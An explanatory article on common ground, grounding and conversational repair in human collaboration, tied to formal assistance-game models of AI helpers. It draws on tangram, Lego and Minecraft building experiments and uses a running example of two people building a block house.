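# Common ground, repair and formal models of AI assistance

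## What is common ground, and why would an assistant need it?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two partners share and know they share. Philosophers and psychologists use the idea to explain how people talk and work together. Since the 2010s, AI researchers have also had a mathematical model of helping, the assistance game, in which a human knows the goal and an assistant must infer it. Both deal with the same everyday situation.

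Ana and Ben are building a small house out of blocks. Ana has a plan in her head and lays the bottom row, leaving a gap for a door. Ben wants to help, but he takes the gap for an unfinished stretch of wall and fills it. Ana says "not there" and lifts off a block. Ben asks "the door?", she nods, and he clears the rest and starts on the next side, all within a few seconds.

Software can now do something that looks similar. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break blocks. The assistant never sees the plan. In one episode it builds the walls too tall, the human breaks a single block, and the assistant breaks the other surplus ones. Whether the assistant did what Ben did, or only got the same result, depends on what Ana and Ben were doing.

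A joint action is an activity that two or more people carry out by coordinating their actions with each other. In *Using language*, the psychologist Clark (1996) gives waltzing as an example. Two dancers who perform the same steps in separate rooms are not waltzing. Clark argues that conversation is also a joint action, with speaking and listening as its individual parts.

To act together, partners need common ground, which is information that each has and can count on the other having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town by emailing them separately or by addressing both in one message. Both men learn the news either way, but only the joint message makes it common ground, because only then can each count on the other knowing it. Similarly, if Ana and Ben each notice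 privately that the wall blocks the door, Ana cannot tell whether to speak up or wait for Ben to fix it. She can tell what to do once she has lifted a block in front of him.

Common knowledge is the strict formal version of common ground, in which two people both know a fact, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Nobody can work through such a list. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four levels alone require 30 separate statements for two people, 120 for three, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Some theorists still hold that common ground must have this endless structure, but their arguments tend to show only that people would be entitled to each further belief, and a person can be entitled to a belief without forming it.

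A finite alternative goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground*, takes it to be the version that people actually use. Partners need a shared basis, meaning some event or situation that meets three conditions:

- both partners have the information that it holds;
- it indicates to each of them that both have that information;
- it indicates to each of them the fact in question.

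Ana's lifting the block in plain view is such a basis. Both saw it, each could see that the other saw it, and it showed that the wall was wrong. From that, either of them could derive any number of levels of "she knows that he knows" without having to keep any of them in mind.

Partners can also be wrong about what they share. Each has only an individual belief about the common ground, and the two beliefs can differ without anyone noticing. Before Ben touched the wall, Ana thought it was obvious to both of them that the gap was a door, while Ben thought it was obvious to both that it was not. According to Clark, people act on these individual beliefs, so they tend to notice a mismatch only when an action or remark doesn't fit.

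Grounding is the work partners do to establish that they have understood something well enough for their present purpose. Repair is the steps they take to notice and fix a problem of hearing, understanding or agreement. When Ben asked "the door?" and Ana nodded, they were doing both.

These ideas have separate origins. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate without talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reproduces one of his cases, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and each heads for the spot that must seem obvious to both. Lewis used such problems in 1969 to define common knowledge and explain conventions. Robert Stalnaker applied the notion to conversation in 1978, treating each utterance as an update to what the speakers jointly take for granted. Stalnaker (2002) traces the phrase "common ground" to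 lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. Clark and several collaborators developed most of the theory of grounding, building on earlier studies of turn-taking and repair by the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson.

An assistant that carries out complete instructions needs little common ground, just as Ben could build from a drawing alone if Ana could hand him one. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) place AI tasks on a scale from one-shot requests, where the input largely determines the right output, to open problems, where the partners have to negotiate goals and scope while they work. They expect the need for common ground to increase as tasks become more open and as AI systems act for longer without supervision.

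There is some evidence that people already feel the lack of common ground. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built on language models. Their accounts repeatedly included exchanges that looked like partnership but left the user to do nearly all the repair, which meant working out what had gone wrong, supplying the missing assumptions and steering the model back. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common or how serious this problem is.

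It is less clear whether a machine can have common ground in the full sense. Poelitz and colleagues themselves doubt that mutual knowledge and belief are a sensible target for people and language models, since a model can repeat a partner's phrase without sharing any plan. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that a chatbot has no biography, profession or town, which are the usual sources of shared background. It suggests that people cope by pretending the chatbot is an unusual kind of person. This may not matter much in practice. Ana needs to be able to predict what her helper will do after she lifts the block, whatever goes on inside the helper. Formal models take this approach and define "belief" without reference to a mind.

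### The block house as a game

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what all the players do. A full description lists the players, their possible actions, how those actions change the state of the world, and the rewards. When the reward is shared, both players receive the same amount. Schelling's department store is a simple case, since the couple either both succeed or both fail. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the pair gains a point for each block they place or break correctly and loses a point for each one they get wrong. If Ana and Ben had played by those rules, they would have lost six points by misplacing a wall of six blocks. Taking it down would have won the points back, but they would have wasted twelve moves.

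A policy is a rule for how a player acts given what that player has observed. It can involve chance, as in "place a block at the side half the time, on top otherwise." Ana's policy can depend on the plan because she knows it, while Ben's can depend only on what he has seen.

The prior is the set of probabilities that the assistant assigns to the possible goals before it has observed anything. Its belief is the same set after updating on what the human does. Bayes' rule governs the update: multiply the old probability of each goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have acted as this one did, then rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols, with b for the belief, θ for the goal, s for the state of the blocks, a for the human's action and π for the policy the assistant assumes the human to follow:

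new b(θ) = b(θ) · π(a | s, θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate the rule with a small building task. The target is one of two four-block shapes, labelled A and B here. Two blocks are already stacked, the human places the third, and the assistant places the last. A person building A alone would have to put the next block at the side, while a person building B alone could put it at the side or on top, and would do each half the time.

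Suppose the human wants A, but the assistant starts with a probability of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. The human places a block at the side. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that move gives 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for A and 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 for B, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The assistant now gives A a higher probability than before, but it still considers B more likely, so it finishes B. Placing the block on top would have been worse, since that move fits only B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that whenever the prior for A is below one third, a human who wants A has no move that prevents this assistant from building B.

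Two features of the example produce that result. First, the assistant interprets each move as if the human were working alone, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a different human model changes the outcome. Second, the human can only place blocks. Ana got her door back by saying two words and lifting a block, but the human in this task can do neither.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which a single decision-maker acts repeatedly without seeing the whole state of the world, and learns about the hidden part from observations. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Once the human's policy is fixed, an assistant that does not know the goal faces a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part. A good policy for a POMDP takes into account both the reward an action brings and the information it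 reveals. Waiting to see where Ana puts her next block brings no reward, but it can still be better than guessing immediately.

### Does the game leave grounding out?

On one view, assistance games omit the common ground that makes collaboration work. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, hold that all collective action depends on common ground and that partners have to update it moment by moment. Records of people working together support this claim. The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, published in 2019, pairs a director, who can see a target structure, with a builder, who cannot. *MDC-R* (2025) reports that the corpus's 509 dialogues average about 30 utterances each, and *Nebula* (2024) mentions builders who ask questions and directors who correct the builder or themselves.

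In the standard game, much of this work is done before play begins. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the best pair of policies as the best that a human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. Several pairs may be equally good, and then the players have to settle on the same one, a problem the paper leaves to future work. Ana and Ben had no planning meeting, so much of what they did was settle such things as they went along.

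The opposing view is that grounding is just optimal play between players who can communicate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though it doesn't reward teaching or learning directly. Their examples include a human who explains how to make coffee and a robot that asks what a button is for. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding is also close to an optimisation problem, since partners seek understanding that is sufficient for current purposes and try to keep their combined effort low. If a question takes Ben two seconds, a wrong wall wastes thirty, and Ana's answer would settle the matter, then asking saves time on average whenever Ben puts the chance of a mistake above one in fifteen.

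The second view seems right about why partners ask questions, but it has more trouble explaining how a question comes to work. Ben's calculation depends on Ana hearing "the door?" as a question about the gap, and on both of them treating her nod as settling the matter. An assistant's belief also differs from common ground. The belief is about the goal, while grounding aims at a mutual belief that one partner has understood the other. In the standard game, the human can calculate the assistant's belief exactly because both players know the prior and see every move, but Ana has to look for signs that Ben has understood. So the disagreement is about whether this background can result from a game or has to be assumed from the start.

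The answer also depends on what it means for a game to "capture" a mechanism such as repair. In the least demanding sense, the game only has to be able to represent the mechanism. For repair, someone can add "ask about the gap" to the list of actions and write down what each answer would reveal. This test is easy to pass because the definition allows almost any set of actions.

A stronger claim is that asking for clarification emerges from optimal play, so that an assistant following the best policy asks at sensible moments without being instructed to. This has explanatory value, but it holds only for the penalties and the human model that the designer chose. For example, an assistant that expects humans to be perfectly clear has no reason to ask for clarification.

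The mechanism may also appear when real people use the system. Such evidence is independent of the mathematics, because people do not follow optimal policies and a designer can get an assistant to ask questions by having it imitate people, without modeling the interaction as a game.

The overbuilt Minecraft wall shows how much these senses can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues list learning from corrections among the behaviours that emerged in their assistant, which also helped real players. Yet for simplicity they assume a human policy that depends only on the goal and the current state of the world. The human in that model breaks a block because it is wrong, never to tell the assistant anything. The assistant can still learn from the correction, but the model leaves out Ana's wish to be understood and the nod that let Ben know he had got it right.

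## How do people establish understanding and repair it when it fails?

Ana could not tell from her own "not there" whether Ben had understood. He might have been reaching for the next block and missed what she said, or he might have thought she meant a different wall. Clark and Schaefer (1989) observed in *Contributing to Discourse* that most theorists of conversation assumed that whatever a speaker says enters common ground at once, or does so unless the listener objects. But a listener who has misunderstood often has no reason to object. Suppose a woman says "She's leaving", meaning that a colleague is quitting her job. Her friend may hear "She's sleeping", think of someone else, or assume that the colleague is leaving her husband. If he says nothing, the two go on with different ideas of their common ground, and their next remarks can add to the misunderstanding.

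### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Schaefer proposed that partners build common ground through contributions, each with two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says or does something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The partners move on once this evidence meets their grounding criterion, which is the level of evidence they treat as enough.

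Their main example comes from a corpus of British conversations that researchers taped in secret. One man asks another "how much does Norman get off", hears "pardon", and repeats the question. The other man then replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The "oh" signals that he has understood the question. The rest of his answer is better evidence, because only someone who took the question to be about time off would name two days. If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the man asking would have known he had been misunderstood.

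The questioner also has to let the answer stand. Elsewhere in the corpus, someone asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the surveyor does. The questioner says no, and explains that the question was who sets the asking price. The listener had accepted the question in good faith but misunderstood it. So partners can tell when they reached an understanding only afterwards, once the reply has gone unchallenged.

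Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. In the block house they might look like this:

- continued attention: Ben keeps watching the wall while Ana talks;
- a relevant next step: he starts clearing the doorway;
- acknowledgement: he nods or says "uh huh";
- demonstration: he shows what he took her to mean, for instance by putting it in his own words;
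- display: he repeats her words exactly.

It is odd that exact repetition ranks at the top, since Ben could repeat "not there" without knowing where "there" is. Repetition is excellent evidence of hearing but rather poor evidence of understanding. It works best when the words themselves matter most. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

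The model seems to imply a regress. If Ben's "uh huh" is itself something he presents to Ana, she ought to accept it, and he ought to accept her acceptance. Clark and Schaefer answer that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their examples, a caller gives a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much" and moves on. The chain ends within a turn or two, when someone just keeps paying attention or takes the next step, because neither needs a separate reply. The computer scientist David Traum suspects that the regress never starts, since an utterance that only responds to an earlier one may not need acknowledging.

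The most common evidence of understanding is also the easiest to misread. According to *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, listeners in problem-solving dialogues often neither accept nor reject a proposal openly, so the speaker has to infer their view from what they say next. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a listener who says "I don't follow" implies that the speaker was unclear, risks looking slow, and adds extra turns for both of them. A listener may therefore pretend to understand and hope to work out the meaning later. An assistant that treats a user's silence as agreement will sometimes be wrong for the same reasons.

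How carefully partners check that they understand each other depends on what they are doing. A guest who has to find the speaker's house will check the address carefully, while someone making small talk at a party will not. Partners in the same exchange can also have different standards for what counts as understanding. Clark and Brennan describe a father who teaches his five-year-old a game and keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied.

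### Four levels of understanding

"Did you understand?" covers several questions, because a remark can fail in different ways. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, separate them with a short exchange from the same British corpus. Alan asks Beth whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". Beth asks "which new signs?", Alan explains that he means "little notice boards, indicating where you had to go for everything", and Beth says "no". For this to work, the two of them have to succeed at four levels:

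1. Attending. Beth has to notice that Alan is speaking to her. If she had missed it, she might have said "What?"
2. Identifying the words. She has to make out what he said. If she had not caught "erected", she might have asked "Did what to the new signs?"
3. Understanding. She has to work out what he means by the words, including which signs he has in mind. This is where the exchange ran into trouble.
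4. Taking up the proposal. She has to consider doing what he asks, which here is answering. She could have replied "I'll never tell."

Success at a higher level is evidence of success at the levels below it, which Clark calls downward evidence. When Beth finally says "no", she shows that she has taken up the question. To do that, she must have understood it, which required identifying the words, which in turn required listening. Alan therefore does not need to check the four levels separately. Success at a lower level does not establish success at a higher one. When Beth asked "which new signs?", she showed that she had heard the phrase, but she did not know which signs Alan meant.

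Downward evidence is stronger when the reply is more specific. Beth would also have said "no" if she had been thinking of the wrong signs and had not been there for those either. A reply like "Only Friday and Monday" is much less likely to come from a misunderstanding. Specific actions are also better evidence. If Ben responds to "not there" by clearing a gap exactly the width of a door, Ana learns a lot about what he understood, but she learns very little if he merely stops building.

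### Sharing the effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners in a conversation try to minimise the work they do between them, from the moment one starts a contribution until both accept it. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. It replaced older theories, which held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will pick out what they mean.

The two principles make different predictions. A speaker who works alone should never knowingly use an inadequate phrase, but one who works with a partner may do so quite often. Planning a perfect description takes time, a long one can be hard to follow in one piece, and the speaker may not know what the partner will recognise, so it can take less effort to try something and let the partner help. Speakers mark these attempts with a rising tone, as in "the person ice skating that has two arms?", or they break a description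 into instalments and wait for an "okay" after each.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested the idea with tangrams, abstract silhouettes made from seven simple shapes. They studied eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, who each had the same 12 figures on cards. The director's cards were in a target order, and the builder tried to rearrange the other set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes total.

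One director began by describing a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". The other pairs went the same way:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed with one simple description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the builder asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

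Pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place, so they were not saving words at the cost of accuracy.

Part of the drop in word count could arise because fewer cards remain as a round goes on, so the director needs fewer words to single one out. In the first round, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position. In the last round, they shrank by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. By then, the directors were relying on names that the pair had already settled.

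Builders helped choose those names. One director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying something and had what looked like an upside-down hat. The builder asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed and used that description in the next round. Builders replaced the director's description outright for only 10% of the figures in the first round, and for fewer later. More often, they asked for more detail or added a detail for the director to confirm.

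Psychologists later called such an agreement a conceptual pact, meaning a shared way of seeing and naming a thing that two partners have reached together and can rely on next time. There can be more than one sensible choice. Different directors saw the ice skater as a ballerina, or as a person leaning left with a tail. One pair never agreed on how to see one figure and got by with "your monk and my machine-gun".

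Eight pairs of students working on one set of puzzles are limited evidence, though other researchers have found the same shortening many times. The principle is harder to test than the shortening. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted words and turns, but they had no common unit for the effort of planning a phrase, waiting for it and working out what it means. Without one, researchers can explain almost any exchange as the one that took the least effort possible. The experiment also did not vary the grounding criterion. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs assumed that both partners set it high, because the task rewarded accuracy.

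### What happens when the partner changes

Directors also had six rounds of practice, which alone might have made their descriptions shorter. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) tested this with 32 groups of three people. In each group, the director did six rounds with one builder and then six more with another, using the same figures. The groups differed in where the second builder had been during the first conversation. The last column counts short definite names, such as "the stair climber" or "stair climber", rather than new descriptions.

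| Where the second builder had been | Seconds for last round with old builder | Seconds for first round with new builder | Words per figure with new builder | Definite names with new builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent beside the director, in view of the cards | 44 | 70 | 15 | 86% |
| Next door, watching and hearing everything by video | 55 | 128 | 23 | 50% |
| In the room, hearing everything but unable to see the cards | 50 | 217 | 46 | 18% |
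| In another room, doing something else | 48 | 196 | 30 | 10% |

Practice helped directors only a little when they were paired with a new builder. They started at 30 words per figure, compared with 41 when the figures were new to them too, and again worked down to about 7. A director who already called a figure "the stair climber" still had to establish that name with the new builder.

The video watchers had seen and heard the same things as the builders who sat beside the director, and the directors knew it. Yet directors used 50% more words with the video watchers, and far fewer definite names. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that a director could see whether the person at the table was paying attention, and could treat that person's silence as a sign of understanding, but had no such evidence about someone next door. As with Betty's choice between two separate emails and one joint message,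 the information was the same, but partners could not count on it in the same way.

The comparison is limited because each condition had only eight groups, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark ran the conditions as separate experiments, with the video condition at a different university. However, the four sets of directors performed about equally with their first builders. Every director also opened with a definite name for the very first figure, without waiting for the silent neighbour to prove competent.

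### How the medium changes the cost

If partners are trying to save joint effort, they should ground differently when the same step becomes cheaper or dearer. Clark and Brennan developed this into a framework for comparing media. They ask whether two people:

- share a physical place;
- can see each other;
- can hear each other;
- receive messages as the other produces them;
- can send at the same time;
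- keep their turns in order;
- can look back at earlier messages;
- can revise a message before sending it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six of these properties, and email only the last two.

Each property a medium lacks makes some ways of grounding harder. Face to face, a listener can easily say "okay" without stopping the speaker. Two people typing to each other cannot time it so well, and the "okay" may interrupt. Face-to-face speakers also have to avoid long pauses, which can look like a refusal or the end of a turn, so they say something imperfect and then correct it. A letter writer can spend an hour on a sentence without anyone noticing, but if the sentence still misleads, the reader cannot interrupt.

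Some of the evidence supports this account. Clark and Schaefer report an earlier analysis of the British corpus, which found that people followed up an answer with an explicit response such as "m" 50% of the time on the telephone and 36% of the time in person, where they could also nod. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump. Instructors were more likely to check that their partner had found a part before going on when they spoke by telephone than when they typed. They also cite earlier work in which people shortened their repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder, with no listener to respond.

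Clark and Brennan name eleven costs but attach no numbers to them, so their framework predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It still helps explain why typed conversation with a chatbot can be laborious. The user can reread and revise a request but cannot check partway through whether the chatbot has understood, so a false assumption near the beginning may shape the whole reply.

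### When understanding fails

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks explained why they used the term "repair" instead of "correction". People often interrupt themselves when they have made no audible mistake, for example to search for a name, or to switch to "the doorbell" after beginning to say "the bell". They also let many real mistakes pass. Repair therefore deals with whatever the participants treat as trouble, whether or not it is an error.

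They then separated the question of who starts a repair from the question of who completes it. Either person can do either, which gives four combinations:

- A speaker says "this year" and changes it to "this quarter". The speaker has both started and completed the repair.
- Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well he was." The listener started this repair, but the speaker completed it.
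- A speaker cannot think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan". Here the speaker started and the listener completed.
- A speaker says that a group was "playing around", and the listener substitutes "fooling around". The listener has done both.

Speakers repair their own words far more often than listeners do it for them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference, meaning a feature of how conversation is organised rather than a wish to be polite. Speakers get the earliest opportunities, during the turn and just after it, and they can also fix a problem after the listener's reply has exposed it. Listeners mostly have one place to start a repair, the turn right after the trouble, and they usually leave the fixing to the speaker. Schegloff, in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, divides the pattern into two preferences, one for repairing one's own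 talk and one for starting the repair oneself.

Clark and Brennan explain both preferences as ways to reduce the joint effort of speaker and listener. A speaker who notices a slip can usually correct it within the same turn, but a listener who has to point it out adds at least one turn and often two.

The early work used English conversations. In the same year, Moerman found that repair was organised identically in three dialects of Tai (*The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*). Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They counted only repairs started by a listener and found 2,053 in 48.5 hours, or one every 1.4 minutes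 on average. After one such repair, the next nearly always came within five minutes.

So people who know each other well routinely misunderstand each other when they talk, or at least suspect that they have. The recordings do not show how often this happens among people working on a shared task, who may have more to check and less patience for checking.

In every language, three formats covered the great majority of cases:

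| Format | Example | What the speaker learns about the trouble | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | There is a problem, but not where | Say it again |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | One part is missing and the rest got through | Supply or clarify that part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | What the listener thinks the speaker said or meant | Confirm it or put it right |

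The speaker can tell from the form of a repair request how much to redo. Suppose Ana says "that block shouldn't go in the front wall". If Ben answers "Huh?", she has to repeat everything, and she can't tell whether he didn't hear her or didn't understand. If he didn't understand, repeating the same words may not help. "Which block?" shows that he heard the sentence but doesn't know which block she means. "The one over the door?" offers a guess that she can confirm with a nod. In terms of the four levels, a more specific question is evidence of success at a higher level, which leaves fewer possible causes of the problem.

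People make the most specific repair request they can, and use open requests such as "huh?" mainly when they have little else to go on. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that a listener chooses an open request 39% of the time in untroubled conditions, 78% when there was noise during the original remark, and 76% when two people were talking at once or the listener was busy with something else. If one open request has failed, the chance that the next is also open falls to about 17%.

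Specific questions take the listener more effort. Open requests averaged about 4 written characters, restricted requests 10 and restricted offers 13. But specific questions save the speaker work, and on average the question and its answer together were about as long as the turn they repaired. Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism here, because a selfish listener could always say "huh?" and leave the work to the speaker. That is possible, but a listener who simply wants the right answer quickly also has reason to be specific, so the way partners divide the work doesn't establish their motives.

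### Do speakers really plan for their listeners?

The work by Clark and others makes speakers look very considerate of their listeners, but some psychologists think this consideration comes late. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Keysar and Horton (1996) argue that speakers first plan an utterance from their own point of view, then check the plan for anything that conflicts with common ground. The University of Edinburgh's page *Common ground* quotes a later version of this view by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar, in which common ground belongs to an "adjustment" stage and does not constrain the ordinary processes of speaking and understanding.

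One argument for this view is that a speaker who planned for a listener from the start would have to keep shared knowledge separate from private knowledge and consult both within a fraction of a second. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, notes that this can seem to require too much memory and computation, and that experiments have found striking cases in which private knowledge intrudes on what people say and how they interpret others.

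Speakers also neglect visible evidence that their partner has misunderstood. In *Let's you do that* (2007), people gave route instructions while a display showed them where their partner was looking. If the partner's gaze left the route, the partner had misunderstood. The instructors were able to use this cue, but they habitually relied on vague and inaccurate spoken feedback instead, and began corrections without first checking the gaze. Under time pressure, they made fewer corrections that included a check. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which speakers constantly monitor their partners, but it fits a weaker theory in which they monitor as much as they can manage.

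Partners may also come to agree without thinking about each other. In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that alignment in dialogue is largely automatic. When one person uses a word or sentence structure, the other becomes more likely to use it too, and similar wording leads them to see the situation in similar ways. On this account, a pair could settle on "the ice skater" because the phrase is fresh in both their minds. They would need to reason about what the other knows mainly when something goes wrong.

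Clark and Krych reply that speakers change what they are saying mid-sentence in response to what their listeners do. When pairs assembled Lego models, directors who could see the builder's work often altered an instruction halfway through. A theory in which the speaker plans and checks alone can't account for these changes. But they don't show that the speaker's first few words took the listener into account, since someone could begin from a private viewpoint and still respond very quickly.

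The experiment on changing partners is better evidence against the idea that people simply reuse whatever comes to mind. All the directors had names like "the stair climber" fresh in memory when the new builder sat down. Most dropped these names if the builder was a stranger but kept them if the builder had been sitting beside them. Neither habit nor a purely private viewpoint predicts this difference. But the transcripts would look the same if directors first thought of the short name and then replaced it before speaking because they noticed the stranger would not know it. The transcripts therefore can't rule out Keysar and Horton's claim, which is about what happens just before people speak.

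Ordinary memory may explain some of what both sides attribute to special processes. The Edinburgh page *Common ground* reports Horton's finding that speakers retrieve information more easily in the presence of a partner they associate with it. They could associate the partner with a particular word, such as "banjo", or with a whole category, such as instruments. A speaker who sees a familiar face may therefore recall the right word without consulting any record of what the two of them share, even though the choice would look carefully planned to an observer.

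These positions conflict less than the debate suggests, because they mostly concern different moments in a conversation. People can rely on automatic habits and their own viewpoint for a first attempt, then use acceptance and repair to find out whether it worked. Dingemanse and colleagues connect the two processes, since almost half of the repair requests in their recordings repeated some or all of the turn that caused trouble, which also brings the partners' wording closer together. When repair is quick, a rough first attempt may minimize the partners' combined effort, in line with the principle of least collaborative effort.

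The order matters to a helper interpreting the first attempt. Ana left a gap in the bottom row because she already saw a door there. She did not mean it as a message to Ben, so a helper who read it as one would have inferred an intention she did not have.

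## What do two people do when they build something together?

People who build together often use blocks to send messages, though Ana did not mean the gap in the bottom row as a message to Ben. A builder may hold up a block to ask whether it is the right piece, or stop with it in mid-air because the instruction was unclear. Clark and Krych call such an act a signal when both partners understand that one of them means to tell the other something. They call it a symptom when it just happens to reveal what someone is thinking, as when a builder mutters over a pile of blocks. A helper can learn from both but is expected to answer only signals.

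### Ten Lego models

Clark and Krych asked pairs of Stanford students who did not know each other to build ten Lego models. Each model had six to eight large blocks and did not resemble anything familiar, so nobody could describe one as, say, a bridge. One student, the director, had the finished model behind a screen, and the other, the builder, had a supply of loose blocks. After each attempt, an experimenter showed the pair any mistakes.

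The partners in each of twenty-eight pairs sat at opposite ends of a table and talked as much as they liked. For half of the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. On every second model, a high barrier kept the partners from seeing each other's faces. Another ten directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders later worked from the tapes, which they could stop and rewind.

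| | Director could see the blocks | Director could only talk with the builder | Builder worked from a tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds to build, after 274 to record |
| Words per model | 213 | 450 | not counted |
| Models with a mistake | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 | 39 of 100 |

The word counts come from 16 of the 28 pairs. A second analysis in the paper gives the time with hidden blocks as 183 seconds rather than 194, but either figure is about twice the time taken when the blocks were in view. Pairs were only 8 seconds faster per model when they could see each other's faces, a difference small enough to be chance.

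Pairs who could talk made very few mistakes whether or not the director could see the blocks, and each mistake involved a single block. They seem to have used much the same grounding criterion in both cases and spent more time and words meeting it when evidence was harder to get. A model of collaboration based only on the finished Lego would miss nearly all of this difference.

Some of the extra effort went into confirming things that were already right. One builder who could not show the director a correctly placed blue block twice described what was next to it and waited each time for a "yeah". When another director could see the same step, she looked at the block and gave the next instruction without her builder saying anything.

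For one of the ten models, Clark and Krych timed how long each block took to reach its correct place and how long the pair then spent checking it. Checking took 5% of the total time when the director could see the blocks and 21% when the blocks were hidden. Each block took about two and a half times as long in the hidden condition, so checking accounts for roughly a third of the extra time, and getting the block to the right place accounts for the rest.

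The tapes were much less successful. Pairs working from a tape got between two and all ten models wrong, and the best of them did only as well as the worst of the pairs who could talk but not see the blocks. When the experimenters gave the worst tape to a second builder, he got nine models wrong, so the errors probably came from the instructions. The directors could take as long as they wanted before speaking, but they apparently could not tell which descriptions were inadequate unless a builder misunderstood them.

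A builder following taped instructions can't ask questions, and the director can't wait, rephrase or answer. Because this comparison removes all of these at once, it doesn't establish which matters most.

### Blocks held up as questions

Clark and Krych went through 16 video clips of eight pairs frame by frame to see what the builders were doing with their hands. They found 332 occasions on which a builder moved a block or hand somewhere and held it still. Most often (40% of cases), the builder was holding a block just above where they thought it should go. In another 25%, the builder was holding up a block, or the model so far, for the director to inspect. Builders hardly ever pointed with a finger.

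The directors treated these gestures as questions. They responded to all but five of about 220, half the time with an explicit verdict such as "exactly" or "no", and otherwise by continuing in a way that implied one. In another 29 cases, the builder held back from the expected next step, for example by keeping a block high above the model. Directors always responded to those by giving more information, never with a yes or no. One director told her partner to put a block "on top of the yellow", saw it stop well short of the model, and added which way it should face.

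When the barrier hid their blocks, builders never held one up towards the director or asked "like this?" or "here?" They did these things only when the director could see the blocks, which is good evidence that they meant them as signals, although they may pause over a spot simply to think.

Because gestures don't interrupt speech, builders could use them to answer before the director had finished speaking. On average, they began moving a block into position about half a second before the description ended. Directors usually responded within a second. Clark and Krych argue that directors had to respond quickly, because a builder who holds a block over the right spot and hears nothing will start to think the spot is wrong.

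This puts a director who is mid-sentence in a difficult position. One director was explaining that a block went on the right-hand half of something when her partner held the block over the correct place. She broke off to say "yes", then finished the phrase with "of the green rectangle". Directors interrupted themselves in this way at least 44 times in the 16 clips, and went back to finish the sentence in only 36% of cases.

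The partners also used timing to work out what an answer referred to. One builder held a block over one spot, then moved it towards another, and heard "yeah" just before the block got there. If he had matched the answer to the block's position at the end of the move, he would have chosen the wrong spot. He went back to the first spot, which was correct.

Another pair used quick guesses instead of a full description. The director said only that the block should cover "the last two", and the builder tried four positions in about four seconds. The director rejected the first three and accepted the fourth. This probably took them less effort than a precise description would have.

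Directors could also give more weight to what builders did than to what they said. One director told her partner to take a green piece, and the builder said "m-hm" but did not reach for it. The director described the piece again, and the builder nodded and said "m-hm" again, still without reaching. The builder had probably understood the first time, since the piece was right in front of her, but the director was relying on the builder's hands for evidence of understanding, and they hadn't moved.

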